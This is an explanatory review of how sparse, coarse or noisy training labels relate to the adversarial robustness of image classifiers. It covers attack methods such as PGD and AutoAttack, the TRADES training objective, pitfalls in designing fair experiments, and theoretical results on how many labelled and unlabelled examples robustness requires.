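# Weakly supervised learning and adversarial robustness: how sparse, coarse and wrong labels affect sensitivity to small input changes

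## Kinds of weak supervision and what an adversarial perturbation is

Weakly supervised learning means training machine-learning models on labels that are few, coarse or wrong. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "dog" for a photograph of a dog. Correct and detailed labels take a lot of work because a person has to look at every example, so many models are trained on weaker ones. Adversarial robustness is how well a trained model's answers hold up when somebody makes small changes to the input in order to cause a mistake. Image classifiers are often very bad at this, and a change too slight for a person to notice can switch the prediction from "dog" to "cat". It is therefore reasonable to ask whether training on weak labels also makes a model easier to fool.

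### Incomplete, inexact and inaccurate labels

*A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhou) divides weak supervision into three types, which *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) still uses. Supervision is incomplete when only some training examples have labels. For example, the internet has far more photographs than anyone can pay to annotate. Supervision is inexact when the labels are coarser than one would like, as when a street photograph is tagged "bicycle" but the bicycle's location isn't marked. It is inaccurate when some labels are wrong, perhaps because the annotator was tired or the image was unclear.

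Most of the named research problems fit under one of these headings.

| Setting | What the training data contain | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | Labels for a few inputs, and many more inputs without labels | Incomplete |
| Coarse classes | "Dog", where finer labels would give the breed | Inexact |
| Multiple-instance learning | One label for a whole bag of instances | Inexact |
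| Partial labels | A set of candidate labels, one of which is correct | Inexact |
| Complementary labels | One or more classes to which the input does not belong | Inexact |
| Noisy labels | One label per input, wrong with some probability | Inaccurate |

In multiple-instance learning, the standard rule is that a bag of instances is positive if at least one instance in it is positive. In Zhou's example from drug discovery, the bag is a molecule and the instances are the shapes it can take. Chemists may know that the molecule works without knowing which shape is responsible. The model has to combine what it computes for the instances into one prediction for the bag, a step called pooling.

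Inputs without labels can help train a classifier. Zhou explains this with data that fall into clusters. To predict the class of a new point, a model has to work out which cluster the point belongs to and then which class goes with that cluster. Only the second step needs labels. This reasoning assumes that similar inputs should have similar outputs, which is already close to requiring robustness.

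Zhou notes that the types often occur together in practice. One type can also turn into another. For example, a semi-supervised method that fills in missing labels with a model's own guesses replaces incomplete supervision with inaccurate supervision. Coarse classes fit slightly awkwardly in the table because whether they count as weak depends on the task. "Dog" is a full and correct label if the task is to tell dogs from cats, and it is weak only in comparison with a data set that names the breeds.

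### Clean error and robust error

An adversarial perturbation of an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is a change $\delta$ that makes a classifier $f$ err, $f(x+\delta) \neq y$, while staying within a size limit, $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. The limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget, and $p$ specifies the norm used to measure size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

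*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, uses the customary budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. This means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied, the customary budget is $4/255$. These budgets are meant to be small enough to leave the true class unchanged. Real attackers can instead rotate an image or shift its colours, and Croce and colleagues regard robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

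Two error rates follow, both over test examples drawn at random:

$$R_{\text{clean}}(f) = \Pr\left[f(x) \neq y\right]$$

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr\left[\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_p \le \epsilon \text{ and } f(x') \neq y\right]$$

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus these two quantities. The label $y$ in both formulas is the true label, so evaluating a weakly supervised model requires a correctly labelled test set, even if the model was trained on poor labels.

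Since an attacker may also leave the input alone, robust error is never smaller than clean error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write the difference as a separate term:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{clean}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the probability that $f$ gets $x$ right but gets some allowed neighbour of $x$ wrong. This decomposition matters for weak supervision because bad labels can raise robust error by making the model less accurate, without increasing boundary error. Calling such a model more fragile would be misleading.

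A toy example from the same paper shows how much clean and robust error can differ. The interval from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with alternating classes. A classifier that has learned every stripe has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%. The second classifier has the lower robust error even though it has learned nothing about the stripes.

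### Measuring robustness with attacks

Nobody can compute robust error exactly for a network of useful size; the problem is NP-hard even for very small ones. Researchers instead run an attack and count the test inputs that the network still classifies correctly. This count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors. Certification methods give lower bounds, which are often much too low.

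The basic attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard choice. It starts from a random point inside the allowed region around $x$. It computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to make the prediction worse, and moves every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ that way. If the new point lies outside the allowed region, the attack projects it back to the nearest point inside. Then it repeats:

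$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the projection. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ from the original input.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as a sign that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This was nearly right for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was about 47% under their attack and 44% under stronger attacks developed later. For many other models, PGD greatly overestimated robustness.

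Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to two causes. One is the fixed step size, which suits some models and not others. The other is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When $p_y$ is extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the model's decisions. One CIFAR-10 model in their tests had 89.48% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but 0% under their full set of attacks.

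This is a particular risk when comparing kinds of labels, because noisy or softened labels can change how confident a model is. If the only attack used is based on cross-entropy, a change in confidence may look like a change in robustness.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a sequence of four attacks with every setting fixed in advance. The first two are forms of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between output scores, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

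Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 models and more than thirty for 8. The test needed no tuning and took about as much computation as existing evaluations. RobustBench adopted it for its leaderboard, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes it as widely accepted.

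AutoAttack is only a minimum standard, however. Croce and colleagues exclude models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the prediction step from the RobustBench leaderboard, because standard attacks can fail on these models even when they aren't robust. Testing them requires an adaptive attack, which a researcher designs for the particular model. AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that qualify. One entry on the leaderboard scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adapted attack, which puts it behind another model at 73.71%.

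### Adversarial training and TRADES

The main defence is to train on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of examples and then updates the model on the perturbed versions. This is typically more than ten times slower than normal training, and it lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. At $8/255$, the adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, a companion data set with a hundred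 classes.

The loss inside the maximum is computed with the label $y$. If $y$ is wrong, adversarial training teaches the model to predict the wrong class across the whole region around $x$, whereas ordinary training does so only at $x$ itself.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different objective, TRADES, that follows their split of robust error into two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \right]$$

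Here $f(x)$ is the model's output probabilities, not just its chosen class. The first term is the usual loss on the clean input. The second penalises the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its output at the worst nearby point $x'$, which moves the decision boundary away from the data. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, increasing it from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. The robust figures come from 20 steps of PGD, so they are probably a little high.

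Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write the second term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is not symmetric, and they point out that the TRADES paper and its published code put the two distributions in opposite orders. Anyone reimplementing the method should check which order they have used.

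The second term of TRADES does not depend on the label $y$, which makes it relevant to weak supervision. Zhang and colleagues noticed this and suggested estimating the term from unlabelled data. However, the term cannot correct mistakes, so if the model misclassifies $x$, the penalty trains it to make the same wrong prediction for nearby inputs.

### Two meanings of "robust"

In the literature on weak labels, a "robust" training method is usually one where wrong labels in the training set do little harm to the model's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Adversarial robustness concerns changes to the test inputs, and the training labels may all have been correct.

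A model can tolerate wrong training labels without being robust to adversarial perturbations. Large networks often fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classify ordinary test data well. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that such networks become more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as the share of wrong labels grows. Results reported as "robust learning with noisy labels" may therefore provide no evidence of robustness to adversarial attacks.

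Some papers use "robust" more loosely. *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning* is about methods that "robustly improve performance", meaning roughly that adding weakly labelled data should not make the model worse. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the probability that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations, which is a weaker requirement than staying correct under the worst one. In its benchmark, adversarial training usually improved this probability too, but training for random perturbations did not reliably give adversarial robustness.

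### Two opposed intuitions

Weak labels could make a model more fragile because they rule out fewer of the ways a network can separate its training classes. Some of these ways rely on the shape of an animal, and others on faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase or imitate. Sanyal and colleagues argue that if the labels distinguish dog breeds, the network should learn features relevant to that extra information. In their experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-100, training on finer labels raised robust accuracy. However, the features that separate two breeds are not guaranteed to be more robust than those that separate dogs from cats. Fur texture, for example, might distinguish the breeds but be very easy to disturb.

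The contrary intuition is that learning to give stable answers "should not inherently require labels", as Carmon and colleagues argue. A robust model gives the same answer throughout a small region around each input, and one can check whether two answers agree without knowing which is right. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) supports this with results on CIFAR-10. Adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones gave over 95% of the improvement in robust accuracy that adding the same number of labelled images would have given.

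Stability alone is of little use, however, since a classifier that always answers "positive" is perfectly stable. Carmon and colleagues assume there are enough labels to train an accurate model first, whose predictions can then replace the missing labels. If there are too few labels, or if the labels are systematically wrong, their argument is much weaker.

The two intuitions may well both be right, because they are mostly about different faults in the labels. The argument from stability concerns missing labels, while the argument from features is strongest for labels that are present but carry too little information. A model trained on a tenth of the labels and a model trained on coarse classes are both weakly supervised, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be equally fragile.

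## Setting up a fair comparison between weakly and fully supervised models

Measuring how a kind of weak label affects a model's robustness requires a second model that was trained with full labels and is otherwise identical. Most published attacks on weakly supervised models lack this control. A successful attack on one of these models is poor evidence that weak labels made it vulnerable, since ordinary networks trained on perfect labels usually fail too.

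A control taken from another paper can differ from the weakly supervised model in more than its labels. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared, for example, differ in architecture, training method and training data, and their robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 ranges from 27% to 64%. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of the labels.

### Damaging only the labels

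The safest design starts from one data set with full, correct labels. The experimenter sets aside a test set with its labels intact and then, without changing any inputs, degrades the training labels in one of four ways: removing some, merging classes, flipping some to wrong classes, or replacing individual labels with one label per bag (a group of items).

An experiment that removes labels must keep the unlabelled images in the training set. Otherwise it mixes the effect of missing labels with the effect of having less data. Training a third model on only the labelled images also helps, because it shows how much the unlabelled images contribute. Researchers have run this kind of label-removal test on SVHN, a data set of house-number photographs.

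Merging classes changes the task, as in tests that train on either the fine or the coarse classes of CIFAR-100. A model trained on dog breeds may mistake a beagle for a poodle, which is not an error if the task is to tell dogs from cats. Both models should therefore be tested on the coarse task, with every predicted breed converted to "dog". The attack's loss should also use the coarse classes. If it is still based on breeds, the attack may use its whole perturbation budget to change predictions from beagle to poodle, and the model with fine labels will look more robust than it is. Adding up the breed probabilities and computing the loss from the total avoids this.

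For flipped labels, the experimenter should report both the noise rate and the pattern of flips. Uniformly random flips are easy to reproduce, but human annotators mostly confuse classes that look alike. When labels apply to whole bags of instances, the experimenter should train the fully supervised control on the same bags with the same pooling step, but also give it a label for each instance.

Experimenters can easily overlook the validation set, which they use to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. If its labels are clean, the weakly supervised model benefits from labels it supposedly doesn't have. Using validation labels as bad as the training labels avoids this but may lead to poor settings, which is arguably one of the disadvantages of weak labels. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter reports it.

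### Training and attacking the models

Architecture, pretraining, data augmentation, optimiser and training length should be the same for both models. Pretraining matters because an image encoder already trained on a million labelled photographs may be less harmed by later label faults. The optimiser matters too. *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2024) found that models trained with stochastic gradient descent were significantly more robust to input perturbations than models trained with adaptive gradient methods.

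Each model is then tested against the same attacks at several budgets, because a single budget can easily miss the effect. For example, two ordinarily trained models may both have zero robust accuracy at 8/255 even if one has much higher robust accuracy than the other at 1/255. A plot of accuracy against budget, from zero up to the point where the attack always succeeds, shows where the models differ. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, runs AutoAttack at varying $\ell_\infty$ budgets on 1,024 validation examples. A sample of this size gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%, so detecting small differences requires more examples.

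The whole experiment also needs to be repeated with several random seeds. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained models on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different seeds. One model had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had higher accuracy under PGD (28.7%) but much lower accuracy under AutoAttack (10.4%). At their default settings, 7 of 10 seeds produced models whose accuracy was at least eight percentage points lower under the gradient-free Square Attack than under PGD.

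If these two models had been trained on different kinds of labels, a single run of each could have suggested a ten-point effect where there was none. Li and colleagues also found the instability more often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the larger number of classes. Merging classes may therefore change how often training is unstable, as well as what the model learns.

### Choosing a measure

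Different measures can rank the same two models differently. The figures in this example are invented:

| Measure | Full labels | Weak labels | Model that looks sturdier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 85% | Not a measure of robustness |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 44% | Full labels |
| Absolute drop | 45 points | 41 points | Weak labels |
| Share of accuracy retained | 52.6% | 51.8% | Full labels |

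Robust accuracy is the right measure for choosing which model to use against an attacker, because it counts every wrong answer regardless of the cause. But the 6-point robustness gap here doesn't show whether the weak-label model is easier to fool or just less accurate.

The absolute drop is the boundary error, which is the share of all test inputs that the model gets right without an attack but wrong under one. It is useful for estimating how much of its reported accuracy a model would lose under attack. When used to compare fragility, it favours inaccurate models, because the drop can't exceed the accuracy a model starts with, and the weak-label model starts ten points lower.

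The share retained is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. It estimates how often a correct answer stays correct under attack, which is closer to what people usually mean by fragility. In the example, the models' shares differ by only 0.9 points. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.7 points, so the data hardly distinguish the models on this measure. The 6-point gap in robust accuracy is much larger than its standard error, which is also about 0.7 points. These results would suggest that the weak-label model is clearly worse under attack, mostly because it is less accurate to begin with.

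Even the share retained can mislead, because the two models get different images right. The less accurate model probably succeeds mainly on easy images, which may also be harder to attack. To check this, the experimenter can compare the models only on images that both classify correctly. In the invented example, say both models are correct on 840 of the 1,000 test images, and the full-label model withstands the attack on 480 of these and the weak-label model on 438. The shares are then 57.1% and 52.1%, a difference of five percentage points that barely showed in the overall ratio.

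No ratio should appear without the accuracies behind it, since even a classifier that always gives the same answer retains 100% of its accuracy.

### Attacks that are too weak

An attack that fails for technical reasons makes a model look robust. If this happens to only one of the two models, the comparison is invalid. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) gives a checklist of such errors and simple tests for many of them. An attack with many steps should lower accuracy more than one with a single step. Accuracy should never rise as the perturbation budget grows, and it should fall to zero when the budget is unlimited. An attack should also use enough steps that doubling them makes no difference; on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, gradient-based attacks generally need fewer than 1,000.

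Gradient-free attacks should also do worse than gradient-based ones, because they have less information. When they do better, as Square Attack did on the unstable TRADES models, the gradients are probably misleading, a problem called gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as robust only if it survives every attack, instead of reporting the average accuracy under the most successful one. They also warn that passing all the tests does not prove an evaluation sound.

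People still miss these signs. In the original evaluation of a defence called Sabre, accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after a one-step attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists this among the evaluation's flaws, and correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, designed tests for six ways in which a gradient-based attack can fail:

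| What goes wrong | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model gives no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | Substitute a simple derivative for that part |
| The gradients are noisy | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random draws |
| The software returns the last point it tried | An earlier point fooled the model but the last one doesn't | Keep the best point |
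| The attack stops too early | The best loss is still improving by at least 1% of its range over the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the model | It fools a simplified copy but not the model itself | Include every part in the attack |
| The attack is stuck where the loss is flat | It fails even with no limit on its budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most used Python libraries for such attacks mistakenly returned the last point.

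Coarse labels create a particular risk of zero gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot, a task with only two classes. For one convolutional network, ResNet-20, the gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero for all 500 marked and all 500 unmarked bubbles tested. The network's probabilities were so close to 1 and 0 that the computer rounded them to those values. A linear model trained on the same images did not have this problem, so PGD would have exaggerated the network's robustness relative to the linear model's.

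AutoAttack's usual answer to overconfidence doesn't work for two classes. Its alternative loss, the difference of logits ratio, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} s_j - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

where $s_j$ is the model's score for class $j$, $y$ is the correct class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. A two-class model has no third score, and the targeted version used in AutoAttack needs a fourth. Someone who merges CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles must therefore modify the loss, as the ballot researchers did. If they simply drop this attack for the two-class model and keep it for the ten-class one, the model with coarse labels faces a weaker test.

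Croce and Hein demonstrated a quick check for this kind of masking. They divided a model's scores by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran PGD again. If the measured robustness falls, the original figure was too high.

### Wrong test labels and unequal budgets

Real weakly labelled data often come with a test set that has the same faults. Suppose that 10% of the test labels are wrong at random. A model with 95% clean and 50% robust accuracy will then score about 86% and 45%. The share of clean accuracy retained under attack hardly changes, but the gap in robust accuracy between two models shrinks by about a tenth. Systematic errors distort the comparison more. If annotators label every wolf "dog" in both the training and test sets, the weakly supervised model gets credit for repeating the mistake, and a model that recognises wolves loses points. If a weakly supervised model beats its fully supervised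 control on clean inputs, it may be repeating such errors, which is a reason to relabel part of the test set by hand.

Bags raise a different problem because they give the attacker more to change. If a bag holds 100 images and every pixel has the same limit, the attacker controls 100 times as many pixels as in a single image, and the largest possible change is ten times as large in the $\ell_2$ norm. The bag model may then look fragile only because the attack on it was larger. A fair report gives the limit per instance, the number of instances the attacker may alter and the total size of the change. It also gives separate results for attacks on one instance and attacks on the whole bag.

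### Unequal convergence

Two models trained for the same time may not be equally close to convergence. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* that incomplete training is itself a cause of sensitivity to small input changes.

Their example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and distinguishes most of them, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. The presence of a beak settles these cases, although it varies much less. Gradient descent uses one step size for both features, and the high-variance feature limits how large that step can safely be. The classifier therefore learns to use wing length quickly and beaks slowly. It may label all the training examples correctly while its decision boundary runs very close to some of them.

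For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks on a simplified data distribution, Haldar and colleagues derived how the number of training steps grows. To get within a distance $\delta$ of the best weights takes on the order of

$$T_{\text{high}} \sim \log\frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad T_{\text{low}} \sim \left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{high}}}{\sigma_{\text{low}}}\right)^2 \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

steps for the high-variance and low-variance features, whose standard deviations are $\sigma_{\text{high}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{low}}$. If wing length varies ten times as much as the beak feature, learning to use the beak takes about a hundred times as many steps. This slow phase matters only when the high-variance features can't separate the classes by themselves.

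The 2024 preprint of the work, *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, tests the idea with ordinary training on images of handwritten digits and clothing. The training loss was near zero after about 10 epochs (passes through the data), but measured robustness kept rising during the 1,000 epochs of training. A second-order optimiser, which adjusts the step size to each direction, made it rise faster. Networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales internal values, showed no such gain.

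On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of ordinary training gave about 60% robust accuracy at 8/255, where such training normally gives zero. This would be better than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but there is good reason to doubt it. The attack took only four steps of 2/255, just enough to reach the edge of the allowed region in a straight line. Thousands of epochs at almost no loss may also have made the network so confident that its gradients vanished. The result needs to be tested with AutoAttack, though the theory could be right even if the 60% figure is wrong.

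Haldar and colleagues' argument affects this comparison, although they did not study weak labels, because wrong or coarse labels could change which features separate the classes and how long a network takes to learn them. Equal training loss, even zero loss, would not show that two models had converged equally. The experimenter should plot both models' robust accuracy throughout training. If one curve is still rising at the end, or if the curves cross, the result depends on when training stopped.

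Under adversarial training, robust accuracy on new inputs can fall as training continues, a problem known as robust overfitting. *ExGrad* (2026) reports that with ordinary PGD adversarial training, this accuracy fell markedly after epoch 100. It is best to report results for both the final models and the checkpoints with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set.

### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

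Some studies test a model with random noise instead of an attack. This measures probabilistic robustness, where the perturbation $\delta$ comes from a chosen distribution within the budget:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[f(x+\delta) = y\right]$$

Random noise is much less harmful than a chosen perturbation of the same size. Suppose a linear score gives equal weight to each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, the score changes 3,072 times as much as it would if only one value moved. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically changes only about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, times as much.

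PRBench, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers 222 models on seven data sets and shows how far apart the two kinds of robustness can be. These are some of its results for one architecture on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of at most 0.03 or 0.12 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, 0.12 |
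|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| On the worst random samples (CVaR) | 89.91% | 0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary model almost always withstands small random noise but never withstands AutoAttack, so a weakly supervised model that does well under noise may have no adversarial robustness. The CVaR model, which trains on the highest losses among randomly sampled perturbations, also shows that weak attacks can overstate robustness. Its accuracy was 41.79% under ten steps of PGD, 33.45% under twenty, and zero under AutoAttack.

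Random noise is still the better test when nobody is trying to cause a mistake, for instance when the concern is a poor camera sensor. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the aim as robustness to most perturbations rather than all. A comparison of labels could reasonably report both measures, as long as it keeps them separate.

The two measures in PRBench also cover different inputs: accuracy under attack counts all test inputs, whereas probabilistic robustness counts only those that the model classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy converts it to a rate over all test inputs. With noise of 0.03, the ordinary model is then correct about 92.6% of the time and the adversarially trained one about 83.5%, which reverses their order in the table. With noise of 0.12, the adversarially trained model is well ahead,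 at 79.5% against 44.6%.

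## How many labels robustness needs in theory

In a simple mathematical model, one can separate the effect of missing labels from that of missing inputs by calculating how many of each a learner needs. In the best-known model, robustness can require far more inputs than clean accuracy does, but the extra inputs don't need labels.

### Two Gaussian classes

The model comes from Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. An input is a list of $d$ numbers. Its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input itself is

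$$x = y\mu + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Positive inputs scatter around a point $\mu$ and negative inputs around $-\mu$, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The length of $\mu$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates are typically of size 1. An attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$.

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ contains one weight per coordinate. The ideal $\theta$ is $\mu$. A learner can estimate $\mu$ from $n$ labelled examples by multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results. This leaves noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each weight.

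Carmon and colleagues give exact formulas for the errors of a linear classifier in this model:

$$R_{\text{clean}} = Q\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right), \qquad R_{\text{rob}} = Q\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta - \epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|_2}\right)$$

Here $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, which is 50% at $t=0$, about 16% at $t=1$ and about 0.1% at $t=3$. The two formulas differ only by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker's best move is to shift every coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which changes the score by this amount.

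Robustness takes more examples because of that term. Noise in the weights does limited harm on clean inputs, because its effects on different coordinates mostly cancel. Under attack these effects add up, since the attacker can exploit every weight, including those that are almost entirely noise. The learner therefore has to average over more examples until the noise in individual weights is small.

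Schmidt and colleagues chose $\sigma$ so that a single labelled example is enough for a clean error of 1%. With the same $\sigma$, they proved that averaging reaches a robust error of 1% after a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. They also proved that any learning method given fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples has an expected robust error of almost 50%, about the same as always giving the same answer. For very small budgets, with $\epsilon$ at most $\frac{1}{4}d^{-1/4}$, one example is enough for robustness too.

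The proof of the lower bound treats $\mu$ as random and estimates it from the training examples. When there are few examples, the best estimate is close to zero because the data are so noisy. If every coordinate of the estimate is smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract the estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given only the training data, the two classes then look identical, so no classifier learned from these data can do better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power. Removing labels can't give the learner more information, so the limit also applies to the total number of inputs, labeled or unlabeled.

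### Replacing labels with guesses

Carmon and colleagues showed that most of these examples don't need labels. Their method, self-training, fills in the missing labels with the predictions of a classifier trained on the labelled examples. The learner then trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were real. In the Gaussian model, both rounds of training use the averaging described above.

A correct pseudo-label adds $\mu$ to the average, and a wrong one adds $-\mu$. If a share $e$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the final weights are

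$$\theta_{\text{final}} = (1-2e)\,\mu + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \tilde{y}_i\,\xi_i$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled inputs, $\tilde{y}_i$ is a pseudo-label and $\xi_i$ is the noise in that input. Suppose a quarter of the pseudo-labels are wrong. The signal shrinks to half of $\mu$ but still points in the right direction, and scaling all the weights by a positive constant changes no predictions. The noise meanwhile averages away as $m$ grows. Wrong pseudo-labels therefore slow the learner down without leading it to the wrong answer.

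The pseudo-labels, however, depend on the noise, because the first classifier computes them from the noisy inputs. It uses only each input's component along its weight vector, so the noise in the other $d-1$ directions is independent of the pseudo-label and averages away as usual. Carmon and colleagues bound the effect of the noise along the weight vector separately.

They set the noise to $\sigma = (n_0 d)^{1/4}$, so that about $n_0$ labelled examples give a useful clean classifier. The table shows their results for $n_0 = 100$, $d = 10^{10}$ and $\epsilon = 0.4$:

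| Result | Formula | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples that suffice for a clean error of at most 1/3 | $n_0$ | 100 |
| Number of examples up to which every method fails to be robust | $n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\,/\,(8\ln d)$ | About 870 |
| Labelled examples that suffice for a robust error of at most 0.1% | $4\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ | 640,000 |
| Unlabelled inputs that suffice for the same robust error, given $n_0$ labels | $288\,n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ | About 46 million |

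Self-training thus replaces 640,000 labels with 100, at the price of 72 times as many inputs.

Uesato and colleagues independently proved a matching theorem for Schmidt's original setting. One labelled example and a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ are enough for a robust error of 1%. Training with full labels needs the same order of inputs. Their proof assumes less noise, $\sigma \le d^{1/4}/32$, so when $d$ is large a classifier trained on one example makes almost no clean errors and its pseudo-labels are nearly perfect. Carmon and colleagues' theorem is the stronger evidence for self-training because it holds even when a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong.

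Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) use a different method in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They first find the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most. This identifies the line through $\mu$ and $-\mu$, but one labelled example is needed to tell which end is positive. Their theorem requires a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$, which in the example above means ten billion instead of a hundred thousand, ignoring constant factors.

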